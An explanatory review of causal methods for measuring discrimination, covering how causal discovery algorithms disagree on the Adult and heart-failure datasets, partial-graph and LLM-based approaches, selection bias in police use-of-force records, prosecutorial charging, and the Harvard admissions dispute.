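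Fair data adaptation is the hardest of these to use in a real decision. A lender would have to ask for each applicant's sex and assess women on education and salaries they do not have. A man refused a loan could call that direct discrimination. Plečko and Meinshausen note that an analyst can even train the model on the original data, provided that new applicants' attributes are adapted. All of the correction then happens when the lender makes the decision.

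Some methods also need less than a full graph but more than a list of attributes. The method in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) needs only a partly known graph of groups of attributes, though it constrains the model's training instead of changing the data.

Lists of admissible attributes are easier to draw up than causal graphs, but some attributes don't fit neatly as either admissible or inadmissible. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2026) gives the example of postcode in a town that depends on one factory. If the factory is about to close, postcode helps predict which borrowers will default, even among people with the same wealth, but it also reveals race. Treating postcode as inadmissible discards this predictive information, but treating it as admissible permits redlining.

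Zheng and colleagues' method, LatentPre, adds an unrecorded attribute to the graph to represent local economic conditions. This attribute influences both postcode and default, and the method estimates it from patterns in the other data. The model can then use the economic information in a postcode without using the postcode itself. The method requires the new attribute to be independent of race. Real economic conditions in a segregated city would not meet that requirement, because a factory closure there may hit one racial group much harder than another.

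## US income and heart failure records: when discovery algorithms give different graphs

In their work on path-specific effects, Zhang and colleagues assume that an analyst can build a correct causal graph of the data. *Causal Discovery for Fairness* (Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2023) compared several discovery algorithms on synthetic and real data and found that the choice of algorithm can change the conclusion about discrimination.

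### Three graphs of the Adult data

Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, ran PC and two other standard algorithms, GES and FCI, on the same attributes from Adult.

GES (greedy equivalence search) scores whole graphs by how well they fit the data, minus a penalty for complexity, whereas PC tests pairs of attributes for independence. GES starts with no arrows and repeatedly adds the arrow that most improves the score. When no addition helps, it removes arrows in the same way.

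FCI (fast causal inference) uses independence tests, as PC does, but doesn't assume that the records include every common cause. It therefore has more kinds of link:

- A → B means that A causes B.
- A ↔ B means that something unrecorded affects both.
- A ∘→ B means that B does not cause A, but the data cannot show whether A causes B or the two share a hidden cause.

Zanna and colleagues looked for directed paths to income from race, sex, age and marital status.

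| Algorithm | What the graph of Adult contains |
|---|---|
| PC | A direct arrow from sex to income, and several indirect paths through marital status, family relationship, type of employer and working hours |
| GES | Far fewer arrows; a direct one from sex to income, but no directed path from race |
| FCI | A fully directed path from marital status only; the rest unresolved |

An analyst who relied on the GES graph would estimate the effect of race on income as zero, despite the 13-point gap between black people and everyone else in the Adult dataset. Zanna and colleagues point out that finding no path from race in one graph is much weaker than showing that race has no effect.

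If their assumptions hold, PC and GES should return the same graph given enough data. Adult has nearly 49,000 records, so the disagreement suggests that some assumption fails or that the tests and scores are poorly suited to these attributes. FCI's graph is the most cautious, but an analyst could settle some of its open questions with temporal tiers, since income cannot change a person's sex. Zanna and colleagues list no such restriction. Their comparison shows which explanations each graph allows, but they did not calculate any effects, so it does not show how much the estimates would differ.

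### How one arrow changes the partition

Suppose a file records only sex, marital status and income, for 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and treat these people as the whole population.

| | Men with high incomes | Women with high incomes | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married | 300 of 600 (50%) | 141 of 300 (47%) | 3 points |
| Unmarried | 80 of 400 (20%) | 119 of 700 (17%) | 3 |
| Everyone | 380 of 1,000 (38%) | 260 of 1,000 (26%) | 12 |

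Sex affects both other attributes. If marital status also affects income, it is a direct cause of income and belongs in Q, the set of direct causes that forms the partition. The partition then has two cells, each with a 3-point gap, so the file passes the test for direct discrimination at a 5-point threshold.

If income instead affects marital status, because people with higher incomes are more likely to marry, then marital status is a consequence of the outcome and can't be in Q. Q is then empty, so all the records form a single cell, and the file fails with a gap of 12 points.

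Every pair of attributes in this file is linked, so both graphs fit the table perfectly and neither implies an independence that a test could check. Putting sex in the first tier doesn't help, because the disputed arrow runs between the other two attributes. Only outside knowledge about marriage and pay can decide between the graphs. Zhang and colleagues made this choice for the Adult dataset by moving marital status to an earlier tier than income.

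FCI adds a third possibility, that marital status affects income and the two also share a hidden cause. In that case neither partition measures the direct effect.

### Heart failure patients and one expert's graph

Without a graph known to be right, researchers can't tell which algorithm came closest. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, used an expert's graph as the benchmark. Their data cover 299 heart failure patients, with 13 attributes including sex, age, diabetes, smoking, blood test results and whether the patient died. They worked with one medical specialist and used published research to decide which attributes affect which.

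They tested PC, FCI, GES and LiNGAM. LiNGAM assumes that each attribute is a linear function of its causes plus random noise that does not follow a bell curve. Under this assumption, we can use the data to infer which of two attributes causes the other. As Binkytė and colleagues explain, if we predict the effect from the cause by linear regression, the prediction errors are independent of the cause, but if we predict the cause from the effect, the errors generally depend on the effect.

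The expert's graph links 27 of the 78 possible pairs of attributes.

| Algorithm | Links that match the expert's | Links the expert's graph lacks | Expert's links missed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 7 | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| FCI | 7 | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| GES | 6 | 1 | 21 | 22 |
| LiNGAM | 10 | 3 | 17 | 20 |

These are poor results, since a graph with no links would make only 27 errors. With 299 patients, the tests are likely to miss weak relationships. The scores also don't account for the direction of the arrows, which the fairness analysis depends on.

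Nagesh and colleagues then split the influence of sex on death into direct, indirect and spurious effects, first with the expert's graph and then with FCI's. The direct effect changed from −6.88% to +3.17%, and the indirect effect from −4.48% to +5.03%.

Neither change of sign is strong evidence. Under the expert's graph, the standard deviations of both effects were above 39%, about four times the size of either shift, and Nagesh and colleagues say that neither direct effect can be distinguished from zero. Under FCI's graph, the standard deviations were below 10%, but the estimates could still be wrong if the graph is wrong.

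With FCI's graph, only ejection fraction, a measure of how well the heart pumps, remained a mediator. The other attributes all moved from the indirect effect to the spurious effect, as if they were common causes of sex and death. But a patient's diabetes or smoking can't have affected their sex. A rule that no recorded attribute can cause sex would have prevented most of these errors, even without other knowledge of the graph.

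Nagesh and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark graph relies on one specialist and that they drew it after the data had been collected. It also contains cycles, which make medical sense because kidney disease can cause anaemia, anaemia can worsen heart failure, and a weak heart can harm the kidneys. But the algorithms they tested and the formulas for the effects normally assume a graph without cycles, so some of the apparent errors may come from the benchmark. Even a precise estimate of the direct effect of sex on death would not show that anyone discriminated, because death is not a decision.

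### Does advice about fairness survive a reversed arrow?

Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, tested whether common ways of making a model fairer still work if the causal graph is slightly different. For Adult, one of their six datasets, the undirected lines left 32 possible complete graphs with PC and four with GES. For each complete graph, they estimated equations, generated artificial records and trained models on those records. They then searched for two graphs under which the same practice had opposite effects on fairness. They measured fairness by the gap between groups in true positive rates, the share of people with positive outcomes whom the model identifies correctly.

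Two methods of correcting a trained model often gave inconsistent results. Setting a separate cut-off for each group was consistent in only 5 of 15 combinations of dataset and model, and calibrated equalized odds was consistent in only 2. For logistic regression on Adult, separate cut-offs widened the gap by 27 points under one graph and narrowed it by 10 under another. Results varied much less when Monjezi and colleagues tested ways of selecting attributes on the original datasets, without generating new records.

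Graphs that imply the same independences can represent exactly the same data if their equations are flexible enough, and a model trained on the same data will behave the same way. The differences must therefore come largely from the simple equations that the researchers fitted and from the estimated strengths of the arrows. For one method of selecting attributes, every pair of graphs in the main comparison had identical arrows and differed only in how strong those arrows were. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that reversing an arrow can turn a good practice into a harmful one.

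Some of the graphs are also implausible. In one of the two graphs of Adult that Monjezi and colleagues use as an example, occupation causes gender. They defend this by saying that occupation shapes how society perceives gender. The artificial records were often unrealistic too. On average, only 46% of those from GES's graphs of Adult were close enough to the real data to pass the researchers' check, and they discarded the rest. The search was designed to find the worst pair, so the results show that a practice can fail but don't measure how often it will.

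### Learning only part of the graph

An analyst needs only Q to measure direct discrimination, so one response is to start at the decision and find only the attributes linked to it. This takes fewer independence tests than learning the whole graph, and a mistake about how two distant attributes are related does not affect the measurement.

The difficulty is telling the decision's causes from its consequences. This is often easy for a loan or a university place, because the bank or university recorded all the other attributes before deciding. The analyst could then put every recorded attribute into the partition, and discovery would only help to keep the cells from being too small. For census incomes, the order of income and the other attributes is in dispute, as the marital status example shows. In both cases, a local search doesn't deal with a hidden common cause of the decision and a mediator.

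It also gives up indirect discrimination. Q shows which attributes the decision depends on, but not how sex or race came to influence them.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Local Method for Satisfying Interventional Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graphs*, start at the other end, with the protected attribute. Interventional fairness requires that a model's predictions have the same distribution whichever value of the protected attribute we impose on everyone. To measure how far a model is from this, an analyst has to adjust for the direct causes of the protected attribute and nothing else. If a learned graph leaves some of its lines undirected, Li and colleagues list every possible set of direct causes:

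1. Take the attributes joined to the protected attribute by undirected lines.
2. Choose any group of them, including none, in which every pair is linked. Two unlinked causes would form a new collider, which the independence tests would have detected.
3. Add any attributes that the graph already shows to be causes.

The bank that considers only income shows how this works. Its records give a chain of undirected lines, postcode – race – income – loan. Postcode and income have no link, so they can't both cause race. That leaves three possibilities:

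| Direct causes of race | Estimated effect of race on approval |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Postcode | 18 points |
| Income | 0 |

Li and colleagues train a model to keep the largest of the possible effects small while still predicting accurately. They don't need to list every complete graph, and there could be an enormous number of them.

Of the responses that produce a measurement, this one requires the least knowledge of the graph. If nothing in the file can cause the protected attribute, as with sex, the only possible set is the empty one, and the analyst does not need to know any other arrow. However, the method does not distinguish between direct, indirect and justified effects. The 18 points at this bank run entirely through income, and the basic method would count them all as unfair. An analyst can exempt income by treating it as admissible, but then has to work out what causes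 income, which brings back part of the uncertainty that the method was meant to avoid.

### Partly directed graphs and clusters

An earlier method, in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022), sorts attributes into three groups: those the protected attribute definitely affects, those it may affect, and those it definitely does not affect. A model that uses only the definitely unaffected attributes satisfies counterfactual fairness if the partly directed graph is correct. A relaxed version also uses the attributes that may be affected.

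The paper tested both versions on simulated data with ten attributes and 20 arrows, using a graph learned by GES. Average unfairness was 0.264 for a model that used everything, 0.203 without the protected attribute, 0.084 for the relaxed version and 0.079 for the strict one. The strict version would score zero with the correct graph, so its 0.079 comes from mistakes in the learned graph. The spread between simulations was nearly three times the average, which suggests that most of the learned graphs did little harm and a few did a lot. Even with the correct graph, discarding everything that the protected attribute affects makes the predictions noticeably less accurate, as Li and colleagues note.

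Chikahara reduces the problem by learning arrows between groups of attributes, called clusters. An analyst might put occupation, working hours and type of employer in an employment cluster, and marital status and family relationship in a family cluster. A graph with fewer nodes requires far fewer independence tests, so there are fewer chances for a wrong result to affect later ones.

The clusters must not create a cycle. If education affects occupation and occupation affects working hours, an analyst can't put education and hours together and leave occupation on its own, because the arrows would run from the first cluster to the second and back. Clustering also removes some of the information used to determine d-separation. Two arrows may meet at a cluster without meeting at any single attribute inside it, so a cluster that looks like a collider may not behave like one. The learned graph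 therefore has extra marks that show which paths carry association and when.

The rest resembles Li and colleagues' approach. The method lists the sets of clusters that might be valid to adjust for and penalises the model for the worst unfairness across them. If it can't find a valid set, it splits the problem clusters into single attributes and learns the graph again. In the worst case, it ends up learning the full graph, which it was meant to avoid.

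Chikahara compared the methods on the Adult and German credit datasets. In the table, accuracy is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and lower unfairness is better.

| | Adult: accuracy | Adult: unfairness | German credit: accuracy | German credit: unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.874 | 0.030 | 0.762 | 0.173 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.764 | 0.015 | 0.750 | 0.151 |
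| Chikahara | 0.829 | 0.014 | 0.760 | 0.065 |

On Adult, the two methods are equally fair within the margin of error, but the cluster method is more accurate. On German credit, the cluster method is much fairer. Nobody knows the true graph for either dataset, however, so Chikahara measured unfairness using detailed graphs from earlier papers. The comparison therefore depends on the kind of graph that the cluster method is designed to do without. Both methods also assume there are no hidden common causes.

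### A range instead of a single figure

Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, keep the uncertainty about the graph and carry it into the result. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Resample the records many times and run a discovery algorithm on each sample, subject to any restrictions that the analyst sets.
2. List every complete graph that is consistent with each result.
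3. For each graph, estimate equations and construct every person's counterpart with a different protected attribute.
4. Record how often the model gives the counterpart a different prediction, and report the range across all the graphs.

In a simulation, Valério and colleagues tested a logistic regression on people with negative predictions. Without restrictions on the graph, an average of 21% of them would have had a positive prediction as members of the other group, with a range of 0 to 60%. Requiring the protected attribute to come first raised the average to 58% and narrowed the range to between 50% and 67%. Instead forbidding one particular arrow from the protected attribute lowered the average to 0.4%, with a range of 0 to 7%. The analyst's choice of restrictions can therefore make the estimates consistently high or low.

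On Adult, the unrestricted analysis pointed to no discrimination, but with great uncertainty. When Valério and colleagues put sex, race, age and native country first in the causal order, it pointed to discrimination against women with little uncertainty. On the COMPAS records, they used a similar order. Of the white defendants who a logistic regression predicted would not reoffend, 26.5% (range 24.5% to 29.1%) would have received a different prediction if they had been black. For another type of model, the figure was 28.8% under essentially every graph.

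These narrow ranges are unsurprising, because counterfactual fairness concerns the total effect of race, and most of the graph is irrelevant to that effect. If nothing can cause the protected attribute and all the equations are linear, switching a person's race changes each of their other attributes by roughly the average difference between the groups, almost regardless of how the arrows run among those attributes. Most of the graph is also irrelevant in Li and colleagues' method. A range for the direct effect alone could be much wider, because that effect depends on which attributes are in Q.

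Valério and colleagues also measure how much the graphs disagree, on a scale from 0 to 1. They suggest that the data don't support a restriction if it increases the disagreement. On Adult, requiring sex and the other early attributes to come first in the causal order raised the disagreement from 0.50 to 0.67. By that rule, the data would count against the assumption that a person's job can't affect their sex, so the rule is unreliable. The graph counts behind the 0.67 also contain an error, because the paper reports 29 distinct results from ten resamples.

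### Asking a language model for the arrows

Discovery algorithms use only the values in each column, but a language model can also use the meaning of the column names. It could rule out income as a cause of sex without using any records. The simplest approach is to ask about each pair of attributes separately, but 20 attributes make 190 pairs. *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring* (2025) describes this as an obstacle to learning complete graphs, proposes a method, and compares it with standard algorithms in a fairness analysis.

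Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, asked a language model for whole graphs instead. The model proposes three graphs from only the attributes' names and descriptions, and a fixed formula selects the best two. The model merges these and edits the result, and a program removes any cycles. This takes three requests regardless of the number of attributes.

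Nagesh and colleagues tested it on a published graph of Alzheimer's disease with 11 attributes and 19 arrows. In that graph, sex affects the score on a cognitive test only through brain volume. For each learned graph, they estimated the effect of sex from 100 simulated patients and checked whether it led to the same conclusion as the published graph.

| How they asked | Average errors in the graph | Runs with the right verdict on sex |
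|---|---|---|
| One pair at a time | 17.8 | 1 of 5 |
| One attribute at a time | 13.0 | 2 of 5 |
| Whole graphs | 9.4 | 0 of 5 |

The method with the most accurate graphs never gave the right answer about the effect of sex. In four of its five runs, sex had no arrows, so the estimated effect was exactly zero and the graph appeared to show fairness. This was largely due to the editing step, in which Nagesh and colleagues had told the model to remove weakly justified arrows. The model deleted every arrow from sex in three of the four runs where the merged graph still had one. Missing the arrow from sex to brain volume counts as only one error out of 19, but it removes the entire effect.

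Standard algorithms did little better. PC and two others found no effect of sex. GES reached the right conclusion by luck, because its graph had nine paths from sex to the test score whose effects mostly cancelled out. Only one of those paths was correct, and its effect had the wrong sign.

Nagesh and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from July 2024, so these error rates are weak evidence of how current models would perform. The published graph was also a single case with simulated data. But the mismatch between overall accuracy and the answer about sex doesn't depend on the model. A better average score doesn't guarantee that a graph contains the one path an analyst cares about, so it makes sense to check that path separately.

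### Causal Cards

Zanna and colleagues propose to record the disagreement instead of resolving it. A Causal Card is a form that accompanies a claim about fairness when it passes from the analysts to auditors or managers. It has six parts:

- the decision and the exact claim
- the graph or graphs behind the claim, and where they came from
- the important assumptions, and anything known to be missing
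- whether the finding holds under other plausible graphs
- a status: stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved
- what the organisation decided to do

Each claim has its own status, so one graph could support a stable finding about sex and an unresolved one about race. The example card for Adult gives the status as "assumption-sensitive / unresolved" because no path from a protected attribute to income was fully directed in all three graphs. According to the card, no firm claim for or against discrimination should be based on one algorithm's output. The card also lists influences that the file doesn't record, such as inherited wealth and unequal access to education.

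A card can be useful even if every graph is wrong, but it doesn't measure discrimination or show which graph to believe. Its value depends on which alternative graphs the analysts include. Zanna and colleagues say weak alternatives should be left out, but give no general rule for identifying them. The Adult card might have been more conclusive if they had first ruled out arrows into sex and race.

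No one has tested whether auditors or managers understand the cards or act differently because of them. Zanna and colleagues recognise that organisations may play down uncertainty when they want approval for a system and emphasise it when they want to put off fixing one. They insist that no one should claim a system is fair because one graph shows no discrimination, and that where serious harm is possible, uncertainty may be a reason for more caution. But a bank that fills in its own card could mark a finding against it as unresolved and carry on lending as before.

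## Police stops and criminal charges: what the records leave out

A causal graph can mislead if discrimination affected who was included in the data, even if the graph correctly describes everyone who was. Police stop records contain only the people whom officers chose to stop. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, argue that using these records to compare how often officers use force across racial groups can hide discrimination, even with a perfect set of control variables.

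### How biased stops hide biased force

The graph has arrows from race to stop and force, from stop to force, and from the officer's unrecorded suspicion to stop and force. Stop is a collider on the path race → stop ← suspicion → force. Since everyone in the file was stopped, the analyst has already conditioned on stop.

Suppose officers see 1,000 white people and 1,000 black people. In each group, 100 are fighting and 100 are jaywalking. Officers stop everyone who is fighting but only the black jaywalkers.

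| | White people: force used | Black people: force used |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped for fighting | 20 of 100 (20%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |
| Stopped for jaywalking | nobody stopped | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| All stops | 20 of 100 (20%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Everyone seen | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |

Officers use force more readily against black people who are fighting, and more often against black people overall. But an analyst who has only the stop records, without the reasons for each stop, sees a 5-point gap in the opposite direction. Preprocessing the data to equalise the two rates would make matters worse, because it would have to add uses of force to black people's records or remove them from white people's.

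Knox and colleagues correct the gap using the share of minority stops that are discriminatory, meaning that the officer would have let a white person pass in the same circumstances. They call this share ρ:

effect of race among stopped minority civilians = observed gap + ρ × force rate among stopped white people

In the example, half of the stops of black people are discriminatory, so the effect is −5 + 0.5 × 20 = 5 percentage points. This matches the counts, since officers used force on 30 of the 200 black people they stopped (15%) and would have used it on 20 (10%) if all 200 had been white.

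The correction doesn't require stops to be fair, but it does require four other assumptions:

- Officers use force only during stops, and the records include every such stop.
- Officers never stop a white person in circumstances where they would let a minority civilian pass.
- Force is at least as likely in situations where officers would stop anyone as in those where they discriminate.
- Once the analyst accounts for the recorded attributes, officers meet white and minority civilians in comparable circumstances.

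The last assumption fails if, for example, police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily and the analyst doesn't adjust for neighbourhood. Knox and colleagues don't claim that it holds, but they point out that earlier studies also relied on it and that selection causes bias even when the assumption is true.

They applied the correction to about 5 million stops in New York between 2003 and 2013, which the economist Roland Fryer had already analysed. ρ can't be calculated from the records, so they took it from other research. The results of one study implied that differences in past arrest rates could not explain 32% of stops of black people and 35% of stops of Hispanic people. In another study, 3.8% of stops of white people turned up evidence of the suspected crime, compared with 2.5% of stops of black people. If the non-discriminatory stops of black people also had a 3.8% success rate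 and the discriminatory ones found nothing, ρ would be 1 − 2.5/3.8 = 34%. If the discriminatory stops found anything, ρ would be higher.

In these records, officers used force against black and Hispanic people 779,894 times. The usual comparison implies that about 75,000 of those cases, or 10%, would not have happened to white people. The corrected figure is about 307,000, or 39%. The correction is proportional to ρ, so halving ρ would give about 25%. The *Corrigendum* (2026) reports that a coding error set ρ to 35% for both groups in one table, and that fixing it changes the results only slightly.

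### Estimating who was missing

Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, object that the effect of race on police use of force among stopped people is a poor guide to the effect among everyone the police see. The two effects can have opposite signs even when officers discriminate against the same group in both stops and force. In their simplest model, this can happen only if officers stop some white people whom they would have ignored had those people been black, a possibility that Knox and colleagues rule out.

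Zhao and colleagues prefer to compare the risk of force for everyone whom officers see:

ratio of risks = ratio among stopped people × (odds that a stopped person is black ÷ odds that a person seen is black)

In the example, this gives 0.75 × (2 ÷ 1) = 1.5, which matches the ratio of 3% to 2% in the last row of the table. Among people stopped in New York, black people were 1.29 times as likely as white people to experience force. After the correction, the ratio was between 13.6 and 32.3, depending on which survey the researchers used to estimate whom the police see.

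Those figures are much less certain than their narrow confidence intervals suggest. On a logarithmic scale, the second factor accounts for at least nine-tenths of the lowest figure (13.6 ÷ 1.29 is about 10.5). That factor compares the people stopped with the population of the New York area, without adjusting for neighbourhood or for what anyone was doing. Like the overall gap at Berkeley, it combines discrimination with every other difference between the groups. Zhao and colleagues accept that they may have overestimated the effect, but they think it highly implausible that this could explain all of it. Their separate estimates for each police precinct show how poorly residents can represent the people officers see, since the Central Park precinct has 25 recorded residents.

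To get better data, Knox and colleagues propose using speed cameras to record passing cars, whether or not the police stop them, and linking the number plates to records of stops.

Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst (2025), in *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force*, found a way to estimate the racial makeup of potential arrestees from police records alone. Potential arrestees are everyone whom at least one officer would have arrested, including people missing from the records. The study compared arrests by officers who worked the same assignments in Chicago and Seattle. Black people made up 56% of those arrested, but a smaller share of those arrested by officers who made more arrests. Using the most active officers' arrests, the study estimated that black people were about 49% of potential arrestees.

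Among people arrested, police used force on 2.3% of those who were not black, and the rate for black people was 0.55 points higher. The correction is:

0.55 + [1 − (0.49 ÷ 0.51) ÷ (0.56 ÷ 0.44)] × 2.3 = 1.1 points

The disparity therefore doubles. About 70% of it remains among people of the same sex and age who were arrested for the same type of offence.

This method assumes that officers on the same assignment come across the same potential arrests, and that the most active officers would make any arrest that a colleague would make. It can't detect discrimination that all officers share. If even the most active officers arrest black people for things they ignore in others, the method counts the black people arrested this way as potential arrestees, so its correction is too small.

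### When someone else makes the next decision

Selection is less of a problem when a different person makes the later decision. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) examines how prosecutors decide whether to charge people the police have arrested. The prosecutor works from a file, so we can imagine changing the race stated in it after the arrest. The arrest may have been discriminatory, but it happened before the prosecutor learned the person's race.

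To measure discrimination by the prosecutor, Gaebler and colleagues need what they call subset ignorability. This means that among arrested people whose recorded case details match, the race the prosecutor perceives must be unrelated to the decisions the prosecutor would make if the file described the person as black or as white. They also need both black and white people with each combination of details.

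Holding the officer's report fixed is close to dividing the records by Q, the decision's other direct causes. In the graph, a suspect's behaviour affects the charge only through the report. Looking only at arrested people opens a path from race through arrest and behaviour to the report, but holding the report fixed blocks it. In simulations with biased arrests, the estimates were accurate when the analyst had the report. Without it, they understated the prosecutor's discrimination, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value at most 30% of the time.

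Gaebler and colleagues then studied felony arrests in a large American county from 2013 to 2019. They adjusted for criminal history, alleged offences, location and other details of each case.

| | Arrests | Charged | Adjusted gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white people | 25,918 | 51% and 50% | −0.8 points (−1.8 to +0.2) |
| Men and women | 34,871 | 51% and 45% | +2.5 points (+1.4 to +3.7) |

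They concluded that perceived race and sex had limited effects on charging.

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) criticized an early draft of this work in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, arguing that subset ignorability is a "knife-edge" assumption that holds only if different biases happen to cancel out. For example, if officers stop white civilians only for assault but stop minority civilians for jaywalking too, the two groups of stops are comparable only if officers are equally violent towards people stopped for either offense.

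That is a strong objection to using the assumption for police use of force, where the same officer's unrecorded suspicion influences both the stop and what follows. It is much weaker for charging decisions. If the analyst has everything in the prosecutor's file, the comparison is valid because of how the decision was made and doesn't rely on biases cancelling out. The draft treated the number of decision-makers as unimportant, but the later version acknowledges that discrimination in an officer's use of force is difficult to measure.

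The two groups also ask different questions. Knox and colleagues ask how an entire encounter would have gone if the civilian had been white, including whether the police would have made the stop, while Gaebler and colleagues ask whether a prosecutor would have treated the same arrested person differently. Prosecutors could treat arrested people fairly even if the police had discriminated severely in stopping and arresting them. In the county Gaebler and colleagues studied, prosecutors charged about 46% of both black and white people arrested for drug possession, but 62% of those charged were black, far above the black share of the county's population.

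### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

The researchers lacked some of the information in the prosecutors' files, such as forensic evidence. A sensitivity analysis calculates how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be related to both race and charging to change the result.

Gaebler and colleagues used a method by Cinelli and Hazlett, which describes a hidden cause with two numbers. One is the share of the remaining variation in race that it explains, after accounting for the recorded attributes. The other is the share of the remaining variation in charging that it explains, after accounting for race as well. The most that the hidden cause could change the estimate is:

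standard error × √[degrees of freedom × charging share × race share ÷ (1 − race share)]

The degrees of freedom are roughly the number of records. Based on that and the published intervals, a hidden cause that explained about 1% of the remaining variation in both race and charging could reduce the racial gap to zero. For the gap between men and women, it would have to explain about 2.3% of the remaining variation in both sex and charging. But the racial gap of −0.8 points is already close to zero, so it matters little whether its sign could change. A more useful test is whether a hidden cause could be masking a gap of 5 points against black people, the usual threshold in the preprocessing literature. That cause would have to explain about 7% of the remaining variation in both race and charging.

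Percentages like these are hard to judge on their own, so Gaebler and colleagues compared them with the effects of recorded attributes. A hidden cause as strong as criminal history or the presence of a weapon could not reverse either result. One as strong as the alleged offence could reverse the racial result, and one as strong as all the recorded attributes except the offence could produce a racial gap of more than 13 points. The finding of limited effects therefore depends on the judgement that the missing evidence is much less informative than either the offence or the other attributes combined.

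Knox and colleagues' ρ can serve the same purpose, since an analyst can report the effect of race for each plausible value of ρ. Researchers have begun to do this for the path-specific measures too. Zanna and colleagues cite Fawkes and colleagues (2024), who show that causal conclusions about fairness can be sensitive to assumptions about hidden causes, and Schröder and colleagues (2024), who present sensitivity methods for effects that the data only partly identify.

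### Criminal records and the Harvard personal rating

Even a complete file can contain the results of earlier discrimination. Suppose 30 of 100 black people and 30 of 100 white people have carried drugs. Police caught 20 of the black carriers and 10 of the white ones. All of them are later arrested for something else. A prosecutor charges 80% of people with a record and 40% of those without one, whatever their race.

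| | Black people charged | White people charged |
|---|---|---|
| With a record | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Without a record | 32 of 80 (40%) | 36 of 90 (40%) |
| Everyone | 48 of 100 (48%) | 44 of 100 (44%) |
| Everyone who had carried drugs | 20 of 30 (67%) | 16 of 30 (53%) |

Dividing people by criminal record correctly shows that the prosecutor does not discriminate directly. But among people who had done the same thing, black people are 13 percentage points more likely to be charged, because the prosecutor relies on a record that reflects biased policing. Gaebler and colleagues exclude this long-term discrimination from their measure, along with any bias in how officers write their reports. Fryer (2020) notes in *A Response to Steven Durlauf and James Heckman* that both critics were sceptical of any analysis that relies on police narratives.

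Whether to adjust for such an attribute depends partly on whose conduct is being examined. Zanna and colleagues observe that one analyst may treat an attribute as a legitimate mediator while another treats it as a proxy for accumulated disadvantage. Choosing redlining attributes requires a similar judgement, but the judgement is harder when the organisation being examined itself produced the attribute.

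When Students for Fair Admissions sued Harvard for discriminating against Asian American applicants, the two sides' experts disagreed about whether to control for the personal rating that admissions staff gave each applicant. The rating was meant to reflect qualities such as kindness and courage, and Asian Americans received lower ratings on average than white applicants. The plaintiffs' expert, the economist Peter Arcidiacono, left the rating out of his preferred model because he believed race had influenced it, and he found a substantial penalty for Asian Americans. Harvard's expert, the economist David Card, included the rating because it drew on essays and recommendations that the other data did not capture, and he found no statistically significant effect overall.

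Both including the rating and leaving it out can cause errors. If race influenced the rating, including the rating hides that part of the discrimination. Including it can also open a path through unrecorded qualities that affect both the rating and admission, as in Kruskal's objection about Berkeley. If the groups differed in the qualities that the rating was meant to measure, leaving it out counts those differences as discrimination. Gaebler and colleagues' approach doesn't resolve this, because the same office gave the ratings and made the decisions.

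The experts also disagreed about whether to include recruited athletes, children of alumni and some other favoured applicants. Arcidiacono left them out, while Card kept them in. In *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (2022), Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom estimated that the admission rate for Asian Americans would be 19% higher without the penalty. Controlling for the personal rating removed less than half of the penalty, so the rating alone does not explain the experts' disagreement.

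The trial court found in 2019 that Harvard had not intentionally discriminated against Asian Americans, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2020. The Supreme Court held in 2023 that Harvard's race-conscious admissions were unlawful, without needing to decide which model was right.

### Whether race and sex can be causes

All these methods treat race or sex as something that has effects. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu reject this in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020). They argue that a causal graph treats sex as a trait that exists on its own and then produces social facts, such as which subjects women study. They think many of these facts are part of what being a woman means in a particular society. If so, it is a mistake to ask what would happen if we changed someone's sex and kept everything else the same, because "everything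 else" includes much of what sex is.

They argue against modularity, the assumption that we can change one arrow in a graph without changing what the others represent. Path-specific effects depend on this assumption because they involve changing a person's sex along some paths but not others. If the usual associations between being a woman and her education, work and family are part of what the category means, cutting them would leave a variable called "sex" that no longer refers to what people discriminate on.

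One reply is to treat perceived race as the cause. A prosecutor can't change a suspect's race, but a researcher can change the word "black" to "white" in a file, or the name on a job application. Gaebler and colleagues define their effect this way, and their definition closely matches the legal idea of direct discrimination. This approach requires data on what the decision-maker perceived. *Crisis Control through Administrative Records*, a 2026 conference paper, matched 735,166 traffic stops in Florida with voter records and found that for black and white drivers, officers mostly recorded the same race as the drivers themselves had. Mismatches were most common for drivers who identified as Asian or Hispanic.

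Knox and colleagues instead imagine replacing the civilian in an encounter with a person of a different race, while the place, the time and any criminal activity stay the same. They treat race as a bundle of traits that can include skin tone, dialect and clothing. An officer's reaction to a person's dialect therefore counts as part of the effect of race, but changing only the race recorded in a file would miss it.

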